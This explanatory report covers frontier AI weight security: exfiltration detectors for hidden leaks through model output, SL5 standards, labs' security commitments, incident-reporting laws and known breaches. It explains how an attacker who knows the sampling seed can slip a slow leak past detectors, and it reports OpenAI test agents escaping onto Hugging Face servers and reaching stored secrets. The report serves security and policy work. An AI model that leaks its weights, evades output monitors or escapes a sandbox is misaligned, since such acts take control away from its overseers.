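Repeating the calculation takes less computation than writing the answer, because the trusted machine already has the whole text and can process it all at once. A mathematical proof that the server ran the model correctly would give more certainty, but for some models it would take hundreds or thousands of seconds per word. Repeating the calculation also detects ordinary server faults, so a lab has a reason to do it even if no one tries to steal the weights.

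Small rounding differences between machines can change the choice when two candidates are almost equally likely. Uncompromised servers therefore produce mismatches too, and the detector has to measure how unlikely each one is. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information. In their example, this limit lengthens the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. They give the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The difference matters to a company that checks millions of answers, because staff who get too many false alarms stop investigating them.

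Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest servers disagreed with the trusted machine on four open models. Fewer than 2% of individual choices differed, but between 41% and 87% of whole answers contained at least one difference. Because an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless, their detector gives more weight to mismatches where the choice wasn't close and adds up the evidence across answers. They set it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the traffic resembles the honest traffic they calibrated it on.

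They then simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The detector caught every attempt by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. They also tested the earlier detector by raising an alarm at the first choice it classed as dangerous. It missed all of these attacks and raised alarms on all the honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine their detector's results over time, so this shows a weakness in one way of using it.

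An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. On one model the detector caught all but the slowest leaks, usually within 100 answers, but on another it caught none within the 250 answers of the test. A real theft would need far more answers, so a longer test might catch some of the leaks it missed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a lab can limit this channel but not eliminate it. The leaks the detector missed carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per piece of text, which would make stealing a large model very slow, but a password or an encryption key is short enough that it could still leak.

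Both papers tested models far smaller than a frontier model. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both, which shows that at least one lab is interested in the method, but not that Anthropic uses it. The check works only if the trusted machine is secure, because an intruder who controls both machines can make them agree.

RAND also lists a simpler alarm, in which a lab puts a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use and investigates whenever someone opens it. These decoys cost little, but many of the experts thought them ineffective, presumably because a well-informed thief would know which copy was real.

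### Attempts to specify SL5

In 2024, RAND considered labs unable to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states with the products then available, the standard known as Security Level 5 (SL5). Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, and colleagues thought some of the missing measures might take about five years to develop. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

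The SL5 Task Force has begun to turn the idea into detailed requirements. It is a non-profit project with more than 50 participants from AI labs, chip companies, data centres and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force published a first version of its requirements in March 2026 and updated them in June. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets out these requirements, adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI data centres.

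The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains 43 controls and aims to protect against top-priority state operations by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. A lab can't easily add a shielded room to a finished data centre or order a chip that nobody has designed. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding that they need it. This goal is sensible if nobody knows when a model will become dangerous enough to justify the expense, but a lab has to pay for much of the preparation before it decides.

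The document is version 0.1, and important questions remain open. For instance, if engineers can't secure fast network links between sites, a lab might have to carry large amounts of data between them on physical disks, which would make it hard to train one model across several data centres. According to MATS's profile *Guy*, about a researcher in the group, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. These mock data centres could show which controls are practical.

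RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 study. It describes an SL5 data centre that only runs finished models, and concludes that a company could build one today with proven technology. The design divides the data centre into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. An attacker who sends data in through a diode can't get a reply back through it.

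The design achieves this by keeping the software fixed, letting few people in and limiting outside connections, which means giving up much of what a commercial lab needs. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It doesn't protect a model while researchers are still training it or while millions of people use it. The model's answers also still have to leave the system, and a diode that lets them through can't detect whether they contain anything else.

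## What security have the labs promised, and what does the law require?

Anthropic promises to protect its model weights well against most attackers, but not all. Other labs' published promises also fall short of SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. The law mostly lets companies choose their own level of protection. California's AI safety law doesn't require a lab to report the theft of its weights if nobody is hurt.

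### Whom Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's main standard is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 was the first model the company released under it (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard has two parts, one to make a model harder to misuse and one to protect its weights. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical blog post, quotes a passage of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that lists the attackers the company's security should stop: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques. The list does not include states that develop new attacks specifically for Anthropic.

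The only insiders the policy originally excluded were highly sophisticated employees working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to its policy updates page (Anthropic (2026)). The 2025 policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore covers a salesperson who tries to break into those systems, but not an engineer who works on them.

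Anthropic explained that ASL-3 addresses the danger of many people getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It argued that they would be more likely to get this help through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals, than through a stolen model, and that only a few employees could steal one. That argument is reasonable for this danger, but not for a competitor or a state, which needs only one copy and one willing engineer. ASL-3 promises less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop them.

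In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls that also address the people its security promises exclude. The controls include two-person approval, temporary access to weights, fake weights as bait and regular sweeps for listening devices. Anthropic can adopt them without promising that they will stop an engineer with access.

The critical post also points out that "corporate spies" would include any who work at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies rent computers to AI labs and develop their own models, and their staff may have physical access to the machines that hold the weights. The post concludes that Anthropic probably doesn't meet its own standard. Outsiders can't check this because it depends on contracts and hardware protections that the companies keep private.

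### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the policy began as a set of conditional promises to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model reached a certain level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

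Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The table shows the main security measures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

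| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for all labs |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Prevent opportunistic theft, for example by controlling outside apps and software updates centrally |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
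| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Experimental security projects and central logs of critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

In the second row, Anthropic recommends SL4 but promises only ASL-3 or better. Even SL4 may be too low for the third row, where Anthropic wants labs to show that theft wouldn't help even teams backed by leading states cause a catastrophe. Only SL5 is meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic does say the requirements should match the strongest plausible attacker outside an agreed safety regime.

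The table has no separate row for hacking ability, although Anthropic held back its Mythos 5 model because of it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Fable 5, the version for general release, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters that block dangerous requests. Stealing Fable 5's weights would therefore be as serious as stealing those of Mythos 5, because the thief could run the model without the filters.

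Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, meaning one that reaches the third row, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. It says it may also choose to pause in other circumstances.

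The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. This is broadly right. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the company's own risk analysis is good enough, and they need the board's approval only if the company relies heavily on comparisons with other labs. But the policy does require some specific things, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months and reporting changes to the protections it has described.

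### Goals with dates

Anthropic moved its more ambitious plans into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are public goals, not firm commitments, and the company grades its own progress. In the October 2026 edition, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It has published the list's general purpose but not the individual items. In October it also added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own data centres.

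Anthropic's deadline for hardening its internal systems against theft may be too late. The company thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027 (the third row of the table). It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening is due months later. Unless it finishes early or the capability arrives later than it fears, it will have a highly capable model before the hardening is done.

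Anthropic moved its deadline for completing the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May 2026 to 30 September so that staff could work on the general improvements. That may have been sensible, since most known intruders have used ordinary weaknesses. RAND's SL5 requires a completely isolated network, but Anthropic said in May that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

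By October the company had prototyped how its main work would run under extreme security. The prototype focused on how much the restrictions slowed people down and did not include matching physical protection. The company plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, which is much easier than isolating research.

The other project checks whether a server's answers really come from the approved weights, a problem related to the hidden leaks that Rinberg and colleagues studied. Anthropic now has a prototype running on the systems that answer customers. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all model output sent between its internal systems, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has not published how often the prototype would catch a thief, so it can't be compared with the detectors in the research papers.

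A third goal is to keep central records of all critical development work by 1 January 2027 and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. In August, the company's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters. For current models, Anthropic says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No company could honestly promise that, but it leaves customers without a guarantee that the protections will work.

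### Who checks the claims

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic and can publish their criticism, apart from confidential details.

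These rules are better suited to reviewing models than to reviewing physical and account security. Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, but does not explicitly require security expertise. It can divide a report between several reviewers, so it could send the security chapter to a specialist. A second review, roughly annual, checks whether the company followed its main procedures. A lab could pass that review by publishing its reports on time, even if its protections were weak.

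METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the February risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR saw non-public material and still published an unfavourable verdict, so such reviews can be independent. But this one didn't audit how Anthropic protects its model weights.

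A case from the other half of ASL-3 shows why outside checks matter. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap in its August risk report, but for eleven months the announced protection had a large exception that the public didn't know about.

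Employees can provide another check on Anthropic, which lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Since July, it has only had to share the full risk report with 200 employees. Before that, the report went to all staff with regular clearance. Others now get a version with minimal redactions. Restricting the full report makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice if the company describes its security too favourably.

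### The other labs' promises

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the date of such a document matters. The table gives four other labs' promises as of 2025, and later versions may differ. These promises come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

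| Lab and date | Promise | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and during development if it reaches "Critical" | Depends on the model's capability, with no RAND level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Those in RAND's levels, up to standard state operations at SL4 |
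| Meta, February 2025 | For the most dangerous models, protection as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | Hackers and thieves generally |
| xAI, August 2025 | Security good enough to protect critical model information | A motivated attacker who does not work for a state |

Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to compare with others because it uses RAND's scale. The company recommends SL4 only for the automation of AI research, and SL2 for several dangers that arise earlier. xAI is unusually clear about which attackers it expects to stop, and it does not mention states. Meta's condition about commercial practicality lets the company decide that a protection costs too much.

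OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic moved in a similar direction a year later. The reasoning makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal who can use one lab's unprotected model gains less from another's. It makes less sense for theft, because a state might still want to steal the better model.

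AI companies made a further promise in the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself an offence.

### Europe: adequate security and five days

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their makers must provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, though the article doesn't define "adequate". They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

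The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They can set this goal according to their models' capabilities. A company that covers only some insiders, as Anthropic does under ASL-3, could argue that it meets this requirement, but would have to defend that limit to the AI Office.

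Under the code, a company has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which explicitly includes the theft of weights. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. The Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on harm that has already happened, so the code is clearer about a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

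OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still follow the Act and show in some other way that its security is adequate. METR (2025) published a free template for a company's safety and security framework, with places for security measures and outside assessors, so writing one need not be a great burden even for a smaller company. The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026 and made information requests that month.

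### California: a theft that injures nobody

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders, as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Weights count as unreleased if the company hasn't published them for others to download, so the rule covers models such as Claude and ChatGPT that customers use online.

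SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. It requires companies to follow the framework they publish, and bars them from lying about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their framework, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This gives published promises some legal force, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

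Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

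A theft that injures nobody therefore doesn't meet this part of the definition. Two other parts also require that harm has already happened. The last part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. It could apply if a model copied its own weights, but not to an ordinary thief. So a developer that discovers a foreign state has copied its best model doesn't have to tell the Office of Emergency Services under this rule, unless someone is hurt.

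Legislators added the injury condition late. An analysis for the California Legislature says they narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting false alarms and harmless access. But a report is most useful before the thief has used the model, when the government can still warn likely victims or try to trace the copy. Injuries might come months later, and investigators might never connect them to the stolen weights.

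The law also requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. A theft could change such an assessment, but a quarterly report can't replace prompt notice of the theft.

### What Anthropic wants the law to say

Anthropic has proposed closing this gap. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, written mainly for the US federal government, would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical incident, even if no one is injured (Anthropic, 2026). A developer would have 15 days to report it after discovering it or learning facts that make it reasonable to believe it happened. The table compares the three sets of rules.

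| Event | SB 53 | EU code | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is injured | No report | 5 days | 15 days |
| A thief copies the weights and someone is injured as a result | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 5 days | 15 days |
| A thief copies training methods but no weights | No report | Depends on whether it counts as a serious breach involving the model | No report |

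The last row describes a danger closer to the known break-ins. Hacktron, Cathedral and whoever recorded OpenAI's meetings are not known to have taken any weights, so neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's proposal would have required an incident report. Legislators could extend the reporting duty to the theft of important methods, which some thieves would value more than weights. Companies would find it harder, though, to decide which thefts to report.

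Anthropic's proposal does cover methods in its testing requirements. Developers would have to test their defences regularly against outsiders and insiders, including how well they protect "algorithmic secrets", and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to run a security programme for the whole development environment and give the agency detailed documents on request. The agency could seek fines for violations such as failing to report an incident, and the fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

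These duties would apply to developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would suit Anthropic, which already does much of what it proposes and would benefit if its rivals had to do the same, but that is no reason to reject them. They would also have legally required Anthropic to report a theft that it could now keep from the state.

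Other states are adding their own rules. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. An auditor could examine exceptions and bypasses that a lab omits from its public reports and that incident reporting alone would not reveal.

Politicians can also ask about incidents that companies don't have to report, but they may not get full answers. In 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar questioned Anthropic about three security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which events it had disclosed to the government, the people affected or the public. Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm, after a review of 141,006 test runs, that there had been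 only three incidents.

### What a stock market listing changes

SEC rules adopted in 2023 require a company listed in the United States to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can't delay that decision unreasonably. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

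The rule doesn't require an injury. If a company's value depends on its best model and a thief copied that model, the company would struggle to argue that investors wouldn't care. It might have to publicly announce a theft that it doesn't have to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of training methods could also be material, so the rule would fill some of the gap left by the safety laws. Google's parent company and Meta are already publicly listed, but the theft of one model might matter less to them because they have large advertising businesses.

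The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, not when the intruder gets in or when staff first notice. A company that doesn't yet know what the intruder copied may need weeks to decide. The US attorney general can also delay disclosure if disclosing the incident would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The government might well want that delay if a foreign state stole a frontier model.

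Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its first public share sale devotes nearly a third of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that hackers, including states, could gain access to information about its models, finances and users. It also warns that attackers could get hired under false identities and that outsiders could pressure employees into sharing sensitive data. ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard, does not cover some insiders, including employees under pressure from a state.

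Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks in such filings. They do so partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks an attack is. But the company can still be penalized if its warnings are misleading. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in.

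## Have frontier model weights been stolen, and could they be?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning one that people can use but not download. Experts disagree about whether a capable state could steal them. Several former US officials and OpenAI employees think the labs are poorly prepared for such a theft. The labs reply that intruders have so far reached only business systems and code.

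### What intruders have reached

The table lists the known incidents since 2022, with the most sensitive thing the intruder reached as far as anyone has made public.

| Date | Target | Way in | Most sensitive thing reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to December 2023 | Google | An engineer copied files | Confidential files on AI chips and software |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's internal forum | Not public | Details of GPT-4 |
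| March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | Someone posted copies meant for researchers | Weights that Meta was already sharing with researchers |
| June 2023 to December 2024 | Five X accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic | Not public | Control of the accounts |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee leaked a copy | Weights of an older model |
| 2024 | OpenAI staff email | Infected attachments | Nothing, according to OpenAI |
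| July 2025 | xAI | A departing engineer copied files (alleged) | Confidential files about Grok |
| November 2025 | OpenAI customers' data at Mixpanel | Phishing text message | Names, email addresses, rough locations |
| Before April 2026 | Claude | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts (alleged) | The model's answers |
| March 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic's packaging error | The program's source code |
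| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Contractors obtained an API key | Use of an unreleased model |
| Spring 2026 | Users of Codex | Poisoned package | Login tokens |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's test agents escaped | Hundreds of secrets stored at OpenAI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI (Hacktron) | Forum server, then copied tokens | Private code |
| August 2026 | Claude users | Infostealers | Customers' sessions |
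| September 2026 | OpenAI | Hidden recorder (engineer charged) | Private meetings |
| October 2026 | Anthropic (Cathedral) | Flaws in suppliers' software | Slack messages, some about its most advanced models |
| October to November 2026 | Perplexity | AI agent | Nothing |
| Revealed November 2026 | OpenAI's national security staff | Impostor on a video call | Plans and opinions |

Weights leaked in only two of these cases, and neither involved a closed frontier model. Meta had been sharing LLaMA's weights with outside researchers, and Mistral's model was old.

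The escaped test agents may have come closest to a frontier lab's weights. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems. There they accessed hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords, tokens or keys. How near the agents came to the weights depends on what those secrets gave access to.

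In a Reuters article from the autumn of 2026, machine-translated as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper contrasts the many reports of Chinese companies learning from American models' answers with the few known cases of stolen weights.

### The forum breach that OpenAI kept quiet

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from staff discussions. According to the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, the details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. Those channels may still have contained sensitive research. OpenAI had decided not to publish how it built GPT-4, and five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. OpenAI says it has since restricted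 access to sensitive work.

Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, but didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). According to the article's two anonymous sources, the executives didn't disclose the breach because the hacker had taken no data about customers or partners, and because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

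The first reason makes sense if the purpose of disclosure is to warn people whose data has leaked. But it has little bearing on national security, because a foreign government would want GPT-4's design more than a customer list. The second reason depends on whether OpenAI identified the hacker correctly. Private hackers sometimes sell what they find, and some work for states. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it knew about, which OpenAI couldn't do alone.

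Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, had written an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He meant that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the breach, he shared the memo with board members and argued that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He says the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and that it disagrees with many of his later claims about its work. Outsiders can't determine why he was fired, but the reason has little bearing on whether he was right about security. The breach supported part of his argument because an outsider had obtained technical details, but it did not show that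 China had done so.

Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive, told ITPro there was a strong possibility that the breach "is not the only one". He based this on state-backed groups' interest in AI companies and gave no evidence of a second case. He also warned that skilled intruders may leave hidden ways back in to keep watching a company or disrupt it later. An intruder with that aim would have good reason to read Slack quietly and touch nothing else.

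The stakes have risen since June 2024, when Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else got hold of the company's latest technology. Two years later, Anthropic was withholding a model from general release because of its hacking ability.

### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, so people who downloaded the files also passed pieces of them to others. Meta could ask websites to take down copies, but it couldn't remove the files from people's computers.

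The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 130 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, with each weight rounded to four bits. Many people already had permission to hold the files, so only one of them had to share a copy for the model to leak, and nobody needed to break into Meta. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July. The Times described the company as believing that the dangers of current AI were slim and that sharing helped people find and fix problems.

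The leak at Mistral, a French AI company, also came through someone with authorized access. In January 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Companies sometimes let a large customer run a model on its own machines, which makes the security of the weights depend on the customer's staff. Both cases support RAND's advice to keep few copies of the weights, but they are little evidence of whether an intruder could get into a lab that never gives its weights to outsiders.

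### A packaging error at Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an AI-generated summary, attributes the leak to an error in packaging the files that users install. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that nearly 2,000 files, with more than 500,000 lines of code, were exposed for about three hours. Anyone who noticed had ample time to copy them, since a program can copy that much text in seconds.

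Claude Code is a program that runs on a programmer's computer, reads files there and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. A competitor could learn from the leak how Anthropic instructs the model and what features it was planning, but couldn't use the leaked code to run Claude. At 40 characters a line, 500,000 lines come to about 20 megabytes, or one fifty-thousandth of a one-terabyte model. A company would notice if it tried to put a terabyte of weights into a software update, so this kind of accident is much more likely to expose code than weights.

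Before the leak, Anthropic had also mistakenly left details of its unreleased Mythos model in a publicly accessible database, where Fortune found them. In a smaller accident at OpenAI, some subscribers saw GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models in the Codex menu, and a few tried GPT-5.5 before the option disappeared. They could use the model through OpenAI's servers, as any customer could later, but had no way to copy it.

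These accidents are a fair reason to doubt that the labs handle routine releases carefully. They are weaker evidence about an attacker's chances of success, because an attacker has to find a way in and can't choose what a careless employee publishes.

### Copying abilities without the weights

Another company can copy some of a model's abilities by using it as a customer. The method is called distillation. One model, the student, learns from the output of another, the teacher:

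1. The company starts with a student model that already handles language fairly well.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of questions on subjects it cares about, such as programming.
3. It saves the answers and, if it can get them, the teacher's intermediate reasoning.
4. It adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar answers.

Developers legitimately distill their own models, often to make smaller and cheaper versions. In spring 2026, two US House committees opened an investigation into Chinese models. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that the committees accepted distillation as a normal technique but objected to companies that used fraudulent accounts to do it, hid behind networks of intermediaries or broke American companies' terms of service.

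Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. Aesop Academy (2026) reports Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. One such account wouldn't stand out, so Anthropic would have had to find what thousands of them had in common. Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges in its own records, but it has to infer who controlled the accounts and whether the answers were used for training. The companies' training records would be better evidence of that use.

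OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded by starting to work together in April 2026 (Urwin, 2026, *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). They share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped to found. This should help if a company blocked by one lab moves to another with the same payment cards or internet addresses.

A developer doesn't need its own accounts if it can buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop, but the trade in conversations much harder. A joint House investigation, whose report the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published in November, also found that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and that much of China's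 apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Outsiders can't easily measure how much, because China also has strong researchers and publishes capable models of its own. China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once and can remove its restrictions. Distillation, which trains another model on the original's answers, produces an imitation, limited by the answers collected and how much the new model could learn from them. The imitation can still be dangerous because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, it can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards, and many harmless answers about defending software may teach it skills that also help attackers.

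OpenAI's defences concentrate on the reasoning that a model generates before it answers, because this can contain useful information that the answer omits. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attackers recovered this hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the tests don't separate their effects. The 0.2% figure also covers only hidden reasoning, and someone training another model can still use the answers, which OpenAI has to send to paying customers.

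A government that can get most of what it wants by distilling a model through ordinary accounts has less reason to risk stealing the weights. If the labs manage to block distillation, theft becomes more attractive.

### The case that a state could succeed

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies. If the rating is right, such an agency wouldn't need a top-priority operation to steal the companies' weights. Reuters' account, carried by Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters couldn't verify it independently.

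Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' practices, said the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, who used to lead intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, said the labs "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and it did not believe that any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

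Former OpenAI staff described similar problems to Reuters, saying that controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees changed these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked. OpenAI says it now reviews such tools regularly.

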